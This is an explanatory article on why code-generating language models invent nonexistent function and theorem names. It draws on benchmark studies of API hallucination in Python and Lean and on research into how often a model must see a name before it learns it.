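# Why code models invent functions and theorem names that do not exist

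## Library names and the ways a model gets them wrong

Large language models, the programs behind chat assistants and coding tools, write software and formal mathematical proofs by predicting text one piece at a time. Both kinds of writing depend on names that other people have already defined, and a model sometimes writes a name that nobody defined. The invented name usually looks right because it follows the naming style of the surrounding text and describes what the programmer wanted. Researchers call this "hallucination", a word they also use for many other mistakes. Models make this mistake now and then with common functions and much more often with rare ones.

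### Functions, lemmas and their names

A library is a body of code that its authors publish so that others need not write it again. Python alone has over 590,000 of them, according to Zhuo, He and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying and Mitigating API Misuse in Large Language Models*. One of the best known, `requests`, fetches data over the web:

```python
import requests

def fetch_data(url):
    response = requests.get(url)
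    return response.json()
```

The `requests` library defines `get`, not the programmer who calls it. A name that a library defines and other code can use is a *symbol*, whether it belongs to a function, a method, a class, a constant, a definition or a lemma. The library's whole set of symbols, with the arguments each accepts, is its *API* (application programming interface). The name `get` is the web's term for this kind of request, but its developers could as easily have chosen `fetch`, and then `requests.fetch` would work and `requests.get` would fail. Reasoning about the task does not reveal which name they chose, so one has to have seen it or look it up.

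Proofs written for a computer have the same dependence. Lean is a language in which a computer checks proofs, and Mathlib is its main library of definitions and proved lemmas. A new proof cites those lemmas by name, and a lemma used this way is a *premise*. *Basics*, a chapter of the online textbook *Mathematics in Lean*, starts beginners on an example of this form:

```lean
example (x y z : ℝ) : x * y * z = y * (x * z) := by
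  rw [mul_comm x y]
  rw [mul_assoc y x z]
```

The first line states what the proof must establish for real numbers x, y and z. The command `rw` rewrites part of that statement using a known equation. The equation `mul_comm x y` says that x · y = y · x, which turns the left side into y · x · z, and `mul_assoc y x z` then moves the brackets so that the two sides match. Someone who knows that multiplication is commutative still needs the exact name `mul_comm` to write the second line. The name `times_comm` would describe the same fact, but the proof would fail because the library has no theorem with that name.

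### How a model writes a name

A model produces text in *tokens*, pieces that may be a whole short word or a fragment of a longer one. At each step it assigns a probability to every token it could write next, given everything written so far, and one of them goes onto the page. A long function name usually takes several steps. Suppose a model splits the lemma name `neg_add_cancel` into three tokens (the real split varies from model to model). Then, for a given preceding text,

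P(`neg_add_cancel`) = P(`neg`) × P(`_add`, after `neg`) × P(`_cancel`, after `neg_add`).

No term in that product refers to the contents of Mathlib. The model has no list of existing names to check its output against unless someone attaches a tool that supplies one. Otherwise it has only its weights, the numbers that training adjusted with each piece of text. Each occurrence of a symbol in that text is one *exposure*. Training gives some probability to real names, but also to a great many strings that name nothing.

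Code models can invent function names even without the randomness that chat tools often use when picking tokens. Jain, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2024), in *On Mitigating Code LLM Hallucinations with API Documentation*, tested models on calls to Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services and had them take the most probable token at every step. The models still wrote functions that neither company offers.

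### Kinds of mistake

The simplest case is a name that never existed. *Construction-Verification* (2026) reports an example from the compiler's error messages on its set of applied mathematics problems in Lean. The model had to show that the convex hull of a set (the smallest convex set that contains it) equals the intersection of all convex sets containing it. Its one-line proof cited `convexHull_eq_sInter`, which would have stated exactly the desired theorem, but Mathlib has no lemma of that name.

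A model can also choose the right function but give it the wrong arguments. *An Empirical Analysis of Static Analysis Methods for Detection and Mitigation* (Miranda-Pena, Reeson and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that passed a `punctuation_pattern` option to `CountVectorizer`, a real class for counting words in documents that does not accept that option. The algebra benchmark *FATE* (2025) describes similar errors in Lean, where a model uses a real lemma but puts its arguments in the wrong order, or uses one whose conclusion does not fit the statement the proof has reached.

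A model can also call a real function that does the wrong job. Zhuo and colleagues mention a model that took an absolute value where the task called for the magnitude of a vector. Such a program may well run, and looking up the function's name won't reveal the mistake.

Library names also change. Older programs for TensorFlow, a widely used machine-learning library, open with `tf.Session()`. Version 2 no longer has `Session` at that location, but a model that learned from the older programs may still write it. Mathlib changes faster than most libraries. In December 2023, *Renaming monotonicity of powers lemmas* (Dillies, 2023) announced new names for 58 lemmas "among the most used in mathlib". For instance, `pow_le_pow` became `pow_le_pow_right`. The lemma stating that −a + a = 0 has also been renamed. A 2024 text of *Basics* cites it as `add_left_neg`, while Loogle, a search engine for Lean's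 libraries, lists it as `neg_add_cancel`.

The last kind concerns prefixes. Lean groups names into *namespaces*, so a lemma `foo` in the namespace `bar` has the full name `bar.foo`, and an author may drop the prefix only after writing `open bar`. People make this mistake too. Rats (2025), who was working through the same textbook, could not get Lean to accept `exp`, the exponential function (*Unknown identifier `exp` Error code*). Other forum users pointed to the missing line `open Real`, which was needed because the function's full name is `Real.exp`.

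From here on, an *invented name* is a symbol that a model writes as if the library defined it, although the library does not. The term excludes names missing a prefix, since the symbol exists under its full name, as well as wrong arguments and unsuitable functions. Names from another version are harder to classify because the installed library does lack them, but a model that writes `tf.Session` is reproducing a name that was once correct. That error comes from old training text rather than scarce training text. It makes sense to separate outdated names from invented ones where the data permit, which is less often than one would like.

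### Where studies draw the line

Jain and colleagues count three kinds of error as API hallucinations: nonexistent functions, wrong arguments to the right function, and existing functions that do not fit the task. They sorted the failed calls of five models, from Google's CodeGemma-7B to OpenAI's GPT-4o, into these three kinds for functions that appear at most ten times in a large public collection of code. Nonexistent functions made up 53 to 59 per cent of each model's failures, although GPT-4o got about three times as many calls right as CodeGemma-7B. Wrong arguments accounted for 24 to 35 per cent and unsuitable functions for the rest.

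Zhuo and colleagues use "hallucination" only for nonexistent methods and parameters, and classify unsuitable functions separately as "intent misuse". They give outdated names less weight because a code snippet often doesn't show which library version its author had installed. Miranda-Pena and colleagues define a library hallucination as code that would work if the imagined functions or arguments existed. In practice, they count four kinds of Python error message, so their total includes outdated names such as `tf.Session` as well as pure fabrications.

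*Beyond Functional Correctness* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) defines hallucination broadly, as any explicit conflict with the user's requirements, the surrounding code or real-world knowledge. This includes a program that multiplies where the user asked for a sum. Of the 1,212 hallucinated snippets the researchers found by hand, 25.99 per cent involved knowledge of a library or the project, and only some of those contained invented names.

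*Refusing the Impossible* (Dasu, Kundu and Tan, 2026) separates hallucinations from ordinary bugs by asking whether a perfect debugger could repair the code without changing what it refers to. A loop that stops one step early is a bug because the debugger could fix it this way. An import of `torchtext.secure_tokenizers` is a hallucination because no such module exists, and the only fix is to import something else. The paper's results should be read with one difference from other experiments in mind, which is that the request often already contains the nonexistent name. When asked for help with `dotenv-vault-lite`, a JavaScript package that nobody had published, 16 of 17 models answered as if it existed, and the largest invented an installation command, configuration options and a security tip.

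The headline percentages are shares of different things, so comparing them does not show whether one set of models is worse than another. Miranda-Pena and colleagues found nonexistent library features in 8.1 to 40 per cent of *responses*. The 25.99 per cent in Liu and colleagues is a share of *hallucinated snippets*, and the 53 to 59 per cent in Jain and colleagues is a share of *failed calls* to rare functions. *A Systematic Literature Review of Code Hallucinations in LLMs* (Gao, Fan and colleagues, 2025), which surveys 60 papers, lists the difference between a hallucination and a mistake among the field's open problems.

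### Checking whether a name exists

Python checks whether a name exists when it runs the line that uses it, and the *Built-in Exceptions* chapter of its official documentation describes the resulting errors. Calling `requests.fetch(url)` raises an `AttributeError` because the `requests` library has no attribute `fetch`. Writing `from requests import fetch` raises an `ImportError`, and importing a library that Python cannot find raises a `ModuleNotFoundError`. Passing an option that a function does not accept typically raises a `TypeError`.

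These messages are good evidence but not quite proof. A `ModuleNotFoundError` may only mean that the package isn't installed on that machine. An `AttributeError` may mean that the code called a real method on the wrong type of object, as can easily happen when a calculation on one column of a table returns a different type from the same calculation on two. Miranda-Pena and colleagues examined 200 apparent hallucinations from each of three benchmarks by hand. In two of the benchmarks, they traced over a third of these to vague task descriptions. For example, the model had returned a table where the hidden test expected an array.

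Jain and colleagues check a model's calls without running the program. They use the official documentation to build a *stub*, an empty function with the same name and arguments as the real one, and count a call as valid if it fits the stub. The method takes little computation and is hard to dispute, but it compares every call with one fixed release of each library, so it can't distinguish an outdated name from an invented one.

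Lean is stricter, because it checks every name in a proof before accepting it. When it can't find a name, it usually reports "unknown identifier" or "unknown constant". Here too, the error doesn't always mean that the name was invented. The Lean Language Reference's *About* entry on the error also lists a forgotten import, an omitted namespace and a local variable used outside its scope. The error can even concern a name that nobody typed. In one of the manual's examples, the user writes the shorthand `.toNat` to mean `Bool.toNat`, but Lean fills in the prefix from the type it expects and reports an error for `Nat.toNat`, which does not exist. Conversely, Lean may by default treat an unrecognised name in the type of a definition as a new variable and raise no error, though many projects switch that behaviour off.

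One can check a doubtful name with Lean's `#check` command, by searching Loogle, or by searching Mathlib's source files for the exact string. *AIProver* (2026), a system that translates research mathematics into Lean, includes this advice in its prompt. The prompt lists three mistakes as the cause of most failures, with "invented lemma names" first, and instructs the model to search instead of guessing. It gives no figures, so the claim rests on experience rather than measurement, but it suggests that the problem was still taking up people's time in October 2026.

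Programmers can check whether a whole package exists by querying a registry, the public index from which they install packages (PyPI for Python, npm for JavaScript, crates.io for Rust). The result holds only for the day of the query. Dasu and colleagues point out that an attacker can register a name that models tend to invent, so that a user who follows the model's advice installs the attacker's code.

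Even with these complications, invented names are unusually easy to study. Gao and colleagues observe that natural language is for people to interpret, whereas a machine must parse and execute code unambiguously. To check a false sentence in a biography, someone has to work out what it claims, find a source, and decide whether the source contradicts it, and two careful checkers may disagree. To check a symbol, a researcher only has to look it up in the finite list of names in a particular version of a particular library. The researcher can repeat this test thousands of times without relying on anyone's judgment. Although it won't detect a function that exists but is unsuitable, it is among the cleanest tests in the study of language models for existence alone.

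The same list includes Mathlib's most obscure lemma as well as `mul_comm`, and a search tool finds either with equal ease. It therefore seems odd that a model's accuracy should depend on how often people have written a name, yet Jain and colleagues found that calls were much less likely to be valid for functions that are rarer in public code.

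## How validity falls as a function becomes rarer in training data

The finding rests mainly on CloudAPIBench, a benchmark that Jain and colleagues built at Amazon Web Services (AWS) in 2024. It consists of 622 short Python tasks, each of which needs a specific function from AWS or from Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform. Cloud services are useful for testing this because they offer many functions, which programmers use very unevenly. For example, public code often adds a user to a permissions group but very rarely sends telephone key tones into a call.

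### How the researchers counted and scored

The researchers listed the functions in the two companies' Python libraries, then searched for each name in The Stack v2, one of the largest open collections of code for training models. To keep unrelated programs out of the count, they searched only files connected with the right company. For AWS, a file had to import Amazon's library (`boto3` or its companion `botocore`) or have a word such as `aws` in its path. They counted every call to a function of that name and every definition of one.

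Functions with 0 to 10 occurrences went into the low-frequency bin, those with 11 to 100 into the medium bin and the rest into the high bin. `add_user_to_group` is a high-frequency function, `delete_blobs` (which removes stored files on Azure) is medium, and `send_dtmf_tones` is low. A task looks roughly like this:

```python
import boto3

client = boto3.client("iam")

# Put an existing user into a permissions group
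response = client.
```

The model continues from the final dot, and here it should write `add_user_to_group` with suitable arguments. The researchers had another language model, Claude 3 Sonnet, turn each function's official description into comments like this. They wrote new tasks instead of borrowing existing programs so that models could not reproduce an answer from memory. Where they noticed that several functions would work, they accepted any of them.

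To score an answer, they took the first function call in it and tried to bind it to the stub, the empty copy of the real function. In binding, Python matches the arguments in a call to the ones the function declares. Binding fails if the call omits a required argument or includes an argument the function does not have. No request goes to Amazon or Microsoft, so a call with the right argument names but a nonsensical value still passes, which makes the scores somewhat too high.

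### The 2024 scores

All twelve models tested did worse at each step down in frequency. The table gives the percentage of valid calls for eight of them. The number after a model's name is its size in billions of weights.

| Model | High (over 100 occurrences) | Medium (11–100) | Low (0–10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 93.66 | 78.67 | 38.58 |
| DeepSeekCoder-33B | 90.24 | 70.00 | 34.83 |
| DeepSeekCoder-6.7B | 88.78 | 52.00 | 13.48 |
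| DeepSeekCoder-1.3B | 79.02 | 22.67 | 5.24 |
| StarCoder2-15B | 88.78 | 57.33 | 24.72 |
| StarCoder2-7B | 86.34 | 47.33 | 9.36 |
| StarCoder2-3B | 84.39 | 37.33 | 11.61 |
| CodeGemma-7B | 87.80 | 52.67 | 12.36 |

The May 2024 version of GPT-4o, the strongest of the twelve models, failed on about 6% of common functions and about 60% of rare ones. The smallest DeepSeekCoder already handled most common functions. A model 25 times its size scored only 11 percentage points higher on common functions, but 47 points higher on medium-frequency ones.

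General programming ability poorly predicted how well models handled low-frequency functions. GPT-4o scored 90.20 per cent on HumanEval, a set of small programming problems, and DeepSeekCoder-33B scored 52.45 per cent, but their scores on low-frequency functions were less than four points apart.

The percentages are based on 205 high-frequency tasks, 150 medium-frequency tasks and 267 low-frequency tasks. With 267 tasks, chance could shift GPT-4o's low-frequency score by about six points in either direction, and perhaps a little more, because up to three tasks can involve the same function. StarCoder2-7B did worse than the smaller StarCoder2 model on rare functions by only six tasks, a difference that is probably due to chance. GPT-4o's 55-point drop from common to rare functions is far too large to be due to chance.

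Converted to counts, the breakdown of low-frequency failures shows that GPT-4o called a nonexistent function in 87 of the 267 tasks, or about a third, and CodeGemma-7B did so in 126, or nearly half.

Jain and colleagues published no such breakdown for common functions, so their figures give only an upper limit on how often models invented names for them. GPT-4o failed 13 of the 205 high-frequency tasks for any reason, so it invented names in at most about 6 per cent of them, compared with 33 per cent of the rare ones. The same calculation shows that the largest model in each of the other four families also invented names at least three times as often for rare functions as for common ones.

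### Whether rarity is the cause

The scores show that models make more errors on rarer functions, but it is harder to tell whether rarity causes the errors. This is partly because the lowest bin combines functions that never occur in The Stack v2 with functions that occur up to ten times. A model can only guess a name that is absent from its training data, but it might reproduce one that appears twice. The bin's average of 38.58 per cent could come from a steady rise in validity between zero and ten occurrences, a jump at the first occurrence, or no improvement until the tenth, and the published scores do not show which.

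The researchers acknowledge that their counts are approximate. They matched names rather than particular functions, so when two services both have a function called `delete`, uses of one can add to the count of the other. The counts also miss some exposures. Amazon's Java version of `add_user_to_group` is spelled `addUserToGroup`, so a search for the first spelling misses it, and a model may also have read documentation or forum posts outside the collection. StarCoder2's training code comes from The Stack v2, so the counts should be fairly close to real exposures for that family. They are only a stand-in for GPT-4o, whose training text is not public. Both show the same steep fall in validity, so a quirk of one collection is unlikely to explain it.

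Results can depend heavily on where frequency is counted. *Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies* (2026) reports almost no correlation (−0.04) between how frequent a medical concept is and how often models invent a code for it. This may not contradict the cloud results, because the frequencies came from the test dataset, and a concept that is rare in a few hundred or thousand test documents may be common in a model's training text.

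Age is a more serious complication, because rare functions are often new. The opening example in Jain and colleagues is a function that Amazon had only recently released. A new function is rare partly because it has had little time to accumulate uses. It may also replace an older function that appeared thousands of times in the training data, in which case the model both lacks knowledge of the new function and has a strong tendency to use the old one. Ashik, Wang and colleagues (2026) observed this tendency in *When LLMs Lag Behind*, where they described 270 recent library changes to eleven older models and asked for code that followed them. Among the answers that failed to adopt a change, 16.4 per cent used the old function even though the prompt explained the new one.

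A 2016 release of Java's standard library allows a partial check, because everything in it predates ChatGPT by years. Wu, He and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Framework for Evaluating API-oriented Code Generation in Large Language Models*, asked models to list useful methods for each of the library's 2,397 classes. Of the suggestions from ChatGPT (GPT-3.5-turbo), 58.1 per cent matched no real method, usually because the name did not exist. An invented method has no frequency of its own, so the researchers counted the public repositories that import the package each suggested method would belong to. The average was 49,959 for correct suggestions and 17,223 for incorrect ones. Popularity was therefore still associated with accuracy when all the real methods were old.

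That measure is coarse, because an obscure method in a popular package counts as popular. Wu and colleagues also found more errors for methods with longer full signatures (the method's name with its argument and return types). Signature length and popularity were correlated, at 0.44 to 0.51, so neither comparison separates their effects.

Jain and colleagues tried to include equal numbers of functions with few and with many required arguments in each frequency bin, so rare functions should not have been harder to call in that respect. They did not balance the length of names or how easily someone could guess a name from the comment. For example, `add_user_to_group` is easy to guess from a comment about putting a user into a group, but other functions may have names that are harder to guess.

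There is fairly strong evidence that the rare tasks were not simply too hard. When the researchers put the correct function's name and argument list in the prompt, StarCoder2-3B made valid calls on 540 of the 622 tasks, up from 260. Only 355 tasks lie outside the low-frequency bin, so at least 185 of the valid calls must have come from the 267 rare tasks, compared with 31 before. The model had failed mostly because it lacked information about the function. The result doesn't show why it lacked that information, but the obvious candidate is the function's scarcity in the training text.

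A cleaner experiment would vary only exposure. Researchers could write a fictitious library and randomly assign each function to appear 0, 1, 3, 10, 30 or 100 times in a model's training text. Random assignment would keep frequency from being correlated with age, length or difficulty. The functions that never appear would show how often the model can guess a name from the library's style alone, and comparing them with functions that appear once would show how much a single exposure changes that rate. Training several models, with the functions reshuffled between groups each time, would reduce the risk that a few easy names skew the result.

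This is expensive with large models. A cheaper version could use an existing model whose training text is searchable. Researchers would count each function together with the service it belongs to, report functions that never appear separately from those that appear once, and compare functions of similar age and name length. The study would still be observational, but it would remove most of the objections above.

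### Names that the training text never contained

Functions defined in a company's private code are an extreme case of rarity, because models are unlikely to have seen them in training. In a preliminary study on an internal Huawei project, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (*Towards Mitigating API Hallucination in Code Generated by LLMs*, 2025) had four models supply 100 calls to third-party libraries and 100 calls to functions defined in the project. The models came from the CodeLlama and DeepSeek-Coder families and had 1.3 to 13 billion weights. On average, they hallucinated in 12.75 per cent of the third-party calls and 85.25 per cent of the project-specific ones. Larger models did only slightly better.

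Chen and colleagues attribute the low figure to the frequent appearance of third-party libraries in training data. The contrast is striking because both sets of calls came from one project and were tested on the same models. However, the study compared two kinds of function without counting how often either appeared in training data, and the absence of Huawei's names from that data is a reasonable assumption. The study's definition of hallucination also includes wrong arguments and misuse of real functions. When the prompt listed the valid functions, the hallucination rate still averaged 44 per cent, so unfamiliar names were not the only difficulty.

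The models got about 15 per cent of the project-specific calls right, presumably by guessing from the surrounding code. On the low-frequency tasks in CloudAPIBench, DeepSeekCoder-6.7B made valid calls 13.48 per cent of the time. The two tests are too different to compare closely, but guessing might also explain this score, so it does not by itself show that the small model remembered anything about rare functions.

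Newly released libraries also approximate zero exposure. In *To See is Not to Master*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested models on two Python libraries that first appeared in 2024, choosing models whose training text was unlikely to include them. On 187 tasks for one of these libraries, `numba-cuda`, the 8-billion-weight version of Llama 3.1 solved 8.13 per cent at the first attempt and the 70-billion version solved 35.88 per cent. However, some of the solutions across the study did not use the library at all, because the models had written equivalent code from scratch. A test that checks only whether the program works can therefore overstate how well a model has learned a library's names.

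Liu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *NovelAPIBench*, closed that loophole by requiring each solution to call the intended function. Their tasks cover functions that 20 libraries had added or changed since December 2023. To collect gaps in each model's knowledge, they gave the model three attempts without documentation and kept only the tasks on which all three failed. This filter removed few tasks, as Qwen2.5-Coder-7B failed all three attempts on 2,145 of 2,329 tasks and the 32-billion-parameter version on 2,028 of 2,258.

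Increasing model size helped much less here than with the rare cloud functions. A fivefold increase raised the share of tasks that Qwen solved at least once from 7.9 to 10.2 per cent, whereas a similar increase raised DeepSeekCoder's score on rare functions in CloudAPIBench from 13.48 to 34.83 per cent. Perhaps a larger model learns more from a few examples but gains little when it has seen none. The Huawei result also fits this explanation.

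This remains a guess because the tests differ in other ways. *NovelAPIBench* requires a working piece of code, not just a single call, and counts a sensible solution that uses an older function as a failure. Qwen's training text may also include some of the functions, since they were released after December 2023 and the model dates from late 2024.

### What is known about newer models

No published study up to December 2026 appears to have repeated the 2024 measurement, with counted occurrences and frequency bins, on current models. GPT-4o's 38.58 per cent is therefore a historical figure and doesn't show how today's systems perform. Updating it would require counting occurrences again as well as rerunning the old tasks, because a function with five public uses in 2024 may have hundreds by now.

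The closest recent evidence comes from *LibEvoBench* (Cipollone, Titov and colleagues, 2026), which sorts functions by library release. The study tested 13 models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, on PyTorch, NumPy and SciPy, three widely used scientific libraries for Python. The models worked without tools or extended reasoning. Because the researchers recorded which names existed in each of 29 releases, they could separate names that never existed from outdated ones, which most earlier studies could not do.

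In one task, the model fills in a missing call in real code from a prompt that gives the library version and describes the function. For functions that had changed between releases, GPT-5.5 invented a name in 3.7 per cent of cases for PyTorch, 1.2 per cent for NumPy and 0.5 per cent for SciPy. Sonnet 4.6 did so in 11.8, 5.1 and 5.0 per cent. Outdated names made up at most about 1 per cent of either model's answers.

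In another task, the model must name a function given only its description and module. GPT-5.1 invented 34.2 per cent of the names it gave for PyTorch, while GPT-5.5 invented only 6.7 per cent. The improvement was uneven across companies, and Google's Gemini 3 Flash still invented 28.1 per cent.

Accuracy stayed flat from the oldest release to the newest on functions that had not changed, but declined towards the newest releases on functions that had. Even GPT-5.5 and Sonnet 4.6 scored 5 to 10 points lower on changed functions than on unchanged ones. Newer functions may appear less often in training data, which would explain the decline, but Cipollone and colleagues did not count exposures. They also report that how close a release was to the end of a model's training data cannot explain the decline.

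Comparing the two tasks gives one more hint about frequency. The code-completion examples come from public repositories, so someone has used every function in them, while the naming examples come from documentation, which also covers functions that hardly anyone calls. GPT-5.5 invented names more often in the naming task for all three libraries, as we would expect if models invent more names when functions are rare. But Sonnet 4.6 invented names less often in that task for PyTorch and NumPy. The naming task also lacks the surrounding code that might help a model choose, so the comparison is weak evidence without a count of how often each function appears.

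## What a model learns from a handful of usages

Researchers have measured how much a model learns from each exposure to a fact, which the CloudAPIBench scores don't show for rare functions. They invent a fact, add it to the training text a chosen number of times, and test whether the model knows it. Their facts concern fictional people, spices and governments, so nearly every step in applying the results to library functions is an inference.

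### What one exposure does

During training, a model reads a batch of text and predicts each token from the tokens before it. The loss for one token is

loss = −log P(token, given the preceding text),

which is large when the model gave that token a low probability. A procedure called an optimiser then shifts the weights slightly in a direction that should reduce the average loss.

Suppose the batch contains a call to `send_dtmf_tones`, a rare Azure function that sends telephone key tones. The token split and probabilities below are made up for illustration.

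| Token | Probability before the update | Upward push (1 − P) |
|---|---|---|
| `send` | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| `_dt` | 0.001 | 0.999 |
| `mf` | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| `_tones` | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The loss raises the score of each correct token in proportion to 1 − P, where P is the probability the model gave that token, and lowers the scores of competing tokens. The increase is largest at `_dt`, where the model gave more probability to ordinary continuations such as `_tone` or `_digits`, and smallest at `mf`, which the model could already predict. Each exposure therefore mostly teaches the model the part of the name it could not already predict.

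Each call changes the weights only slightly because it shares its update with a great deal of other text. OLMo-7B, an open model with 7 billion weights, was trained on about 4 million tokens per update, according to the training figures in *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025). The four tokens of the function's name would be about a millionth of that. The other text in the update changes the same weights, and the text in the next update probably doesn't mention the function.

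In *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) tracked what a model learns from a few mentions of new information. They resumed training partly trained versions of OLMo and inserted passages about fictional subjects, such as a government of Mars. Some passages appeared once and others ten times, 100 updates apart. After every update, the researchers recorded the probability the model gave key phrases, such as "Zorgon's leadership" at the end of a sentence about Martian reform.

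The probability jumped after each insertion and then sank as training moved on to other text. To measure the loss, Chang and colleagues compared the log probability ℓ at three moments:

share retained after t updates = (ℓ at t − ℓ before the first exposure) / (ℓ at the last peak − ℓ before the first exposure).

The share of the gain that the model kept, from 1 (all of it) to 0 (none), fell along a power law, quickly at first and then more slowly. If the share reaches 0 before the model sees the fact again, the model has to start over, and repeated exposures never add up. Chang and colleagues suggest that this explains why models know so little about rare subjects.

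### How many exposures a fact needs

In *What the Loss Curve Misses*, Lu and Zhang (2026) controlled the number of exposures over a whole training run. They wrote biographies of 20,000 fictional people, each with six facts such as a birth city and an employer, and mixed them into educational web text to make a billion tokens. Some people appeared once, others 2, 4, 8 and so on up to 256 times. They trained a model with about 40 million weights on this text, then had it complete sentences about these people.

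The model rarely learned facts that it had seen eight times or fewer. Recall rose from about 20 to 80 per cent as exposures increased from roughly 10 to 100. The test was fairly easy because the model had seen the same sentence patterns in training and only had to get the first token of the answer right.

A model of the same design learned much more from few exposures when its training text consisted only of biographies, recalling about half of the facts it had seen one to eight times. That run took about 2,000 updates instead of 30,000, so a person's biographies came closer together and the model had less time to forget them. The two runs also differed in vocabulary, so spacing may not explain the whole gap, but Chang and colleagues' results would predict a gap in this direction.

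Lu and Zhang describe learning with a simple threshold. If each exposure makes progress P towards a fact, and the model recalls the fact once its total progress passes τ, then it needs

n = τ / P exposures.

The formula leaves out forgetting, but it shows why anything that weakens each exposure makes rare facts harder to learn. Lu and Zhang weakened exposures by training with 4-bit arithmetic instead of the usual 16-bit, because the lower precision adds noise to each update. On web text, the 4-bit model needed about 1.5 times as many exposures for the same recall, yet its average loss on ordinary text was only about 2 per cent worse. Developers who judge a training run by its average loss could easily miss this difference, because common material dominates the average.

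In *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (2026), Gaber, Dolev and colleagues found a curve that rises over a longer range of exposures. They trained models with 360 million weights on text that contained 2,048 invented facts, such as "Arqous is a spice extracted from celery stalks". Each fact appeared in 200 to 300 short, differently worded documents, and they tested the models on new four-choice questions. Accuracy in English rose from 34 per cent with no exposures to 96 per cent, climbing quickly up to about 300 exposures and levelling off near 1,000.

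The two studies differ in model size, training text, facts and test, so the gap between 100 and 1,000 exposures has no single explanation. The number of exposures a language model needs to learn something is evidently not fixed. But in both studies, a small model is still near the bottom of the curve after five or ten exposures.

Results are less clear-cut for real facts than for invented ones. In *LMEnt*, Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025) labelled every mention of a person, place or thing in English Wikipedia, including indirect ones such as "the team", and then trained models on the text. The labels let them count the passages that mention both halves of a fact, such as a person and that person's religion. They tested a model with a billion weights every 20,000 training updates.

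Between tests, the model learned 8 per cent of the facts that had appeared in only 1 to 10 passages. It also got 5.2 per cent of the facts that had appeared in more than 1,000 passages wrong after getting them right at the previous test. It still did better on frequent facts overall. Some of its correct answers on rare facts may be lucky guesses, since a person's name can suggest a country or a religion, and a passage that mentions both halves of a fact need not state it. For the most frequent facts, the model tended to answer correctly when the passages named both halves outright instead of using a pronoun or description. A fact counted in a thousand passages can therefore be clearly stated in far fewer.

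Liu and colleagues looked for a cut-off in OLMo-7B, using 1,197 facts and counting the documents that mention both halves of each. For English, a cut-off of 108 documents best separated the facts the model recalled from those it didn't, sorting 82 per cent of them correctly. Predicting success every time would have been almost as accurate, because OLMo answered about 80 per cent of the English questions correctly. The figure of 108 is better read as a rough indication than as a threshold, and the model still recalled seven facts that fell below it.

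### A function seen 5 times and one seen 200 times

In a training run of 400,000 updates, the length of the OLMo run that Liu and colleagues studied, a function with 200 evenly spaced exposures appears every 2,000 updates, and a function with 5 appears every 80,000. Both intervals are far longer than the 100 updates in Chang and colleagues' experiment.

Suppose that each exposure adds g to the log probability of the name, and that a share r of the accumulated gain survives until the next exposure. After n exposures, the total gain is

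g × (1 + r + r² + … + rⁿ⁻¹) = g × (1 − rⁿ) / (1 − r).

Suppose g is 0.5 and 90 per cent of the gain remains after every 2,000 updates. For the function with 200 exposures, the total approaches 0.5 × 10 = 5. For the other function, only 0.9⁴⁰, or about 1.5 per cent, of a gain remains after 80,000 updates, so the total is barely more than the 0.5 from its latest exposure.

A gain of 5 in log probability multiplies the probability by about 148, and a gain of 0.5 multiplies it by about 1.7. If both names started at 0.5 per cent, the first would reach about 74 per cent just after its last exposure and the second about 0.8 per cent. With a fortieth of the exposures, the second function has kept a tenth of the gain, which leaves its name much less likely than more ordinary alternatives.

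The values of g and r are made up, and the constant rate of forgetting is a simplification. Chang and colleagues found that forgetting follows a power law, so it slows over time, and old exposures may have more effect than this calculation assumes. The number of exposures needed also depends on the starting probability. After a comment about adding a user to a group, `add_user_to_group` might start at 30 per cent, and then a few exposures could be enough.

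The measured curves give different answers to the same comparison. In Lu and Zhang's web-text run, a fact seen 5 times was rarely recalled, while one seen 200 times would be above 80 per cent. Christoph, Ploner and colleagues (2025), in *From Data to Knowledge*, found a much gentler slope for real facts in Wikipedia. They trained eight models and fitted the chance of a correct answer after x exposures with a curve that comes to

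F(x) = 1 − 0.88 / (1 + x)^α,

where α measures how efficiently a model learns. For a Llama-type model with 360 million weights, α was 0.120. The formula then gives 29 per cent for 5 exposures and 53 per cent for 200, and it gives 12 per cent for none at all.

The slope is gentle partly because the models only had to rank a list of possible answers. Real facts also vary in how easily a model can guess them, which blurs the average. Function names probably vary in the same way, since some follow directly from the task and others contain an odd abbreviation. For code, the nearest comparison is between CloudAPIBench's lowest- and highest-frequency bins, which would hold these two functions, but nobody controlled how often the models saw each function.

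The number of times a name appears in a collection of code can also understate how often a model is trained on it. Developers often train on the same text several times, and Gottesman and colleagues did so up to six times. With six passes, five occurrences would give thirty exposures, but only to the same five lines.

### Whether larger models need fewer exposures

Chang and colleagues found that each exposure to a fact raised its probability more in the 7-billion-weight OLMo than in the 1-billion-weight version. But the gain was no larger in a model already trained on 1.5 trillion tokens than in one trained on 170 billion.

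The two Wikipedia studies differ on which facts larger models do better on. Gottesman and colleagues compared models with 170 million to a billion weights and found that the larger ones did better on facts in at least 100 passages, but little better on rarer facts. Christoph and colleagues compared models of roughly 200 and 400 million weights and found nearly the opposite. Their larger Llama-type model scored 32.7 per cent on facts in fewer than 1,024 sentences, compared with 29.1 per cent for the smaller one, but 85.4 per cent on the rest, compared with 88.7 per cent.

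The difference may come from how the researchers tested the models. Gottesman and colleagues had the model write the answer, whereas Christoph and colleagues had it rank the options. A model that remembers a rare fact slightly better could rank the right answer first in a short list and still be unlikely to write it unprompted. Writing a function name is more like Gottesman and colleagues' test, which would suggest that size helps little with rare functions. However, the largest DeepSeekCoder did much better on rare cloud functions than the smallest. Those two models differ far more in size than the models in either Wikipedia study, so the Wikipedia studies may have compared models too close in size to show the benefit.

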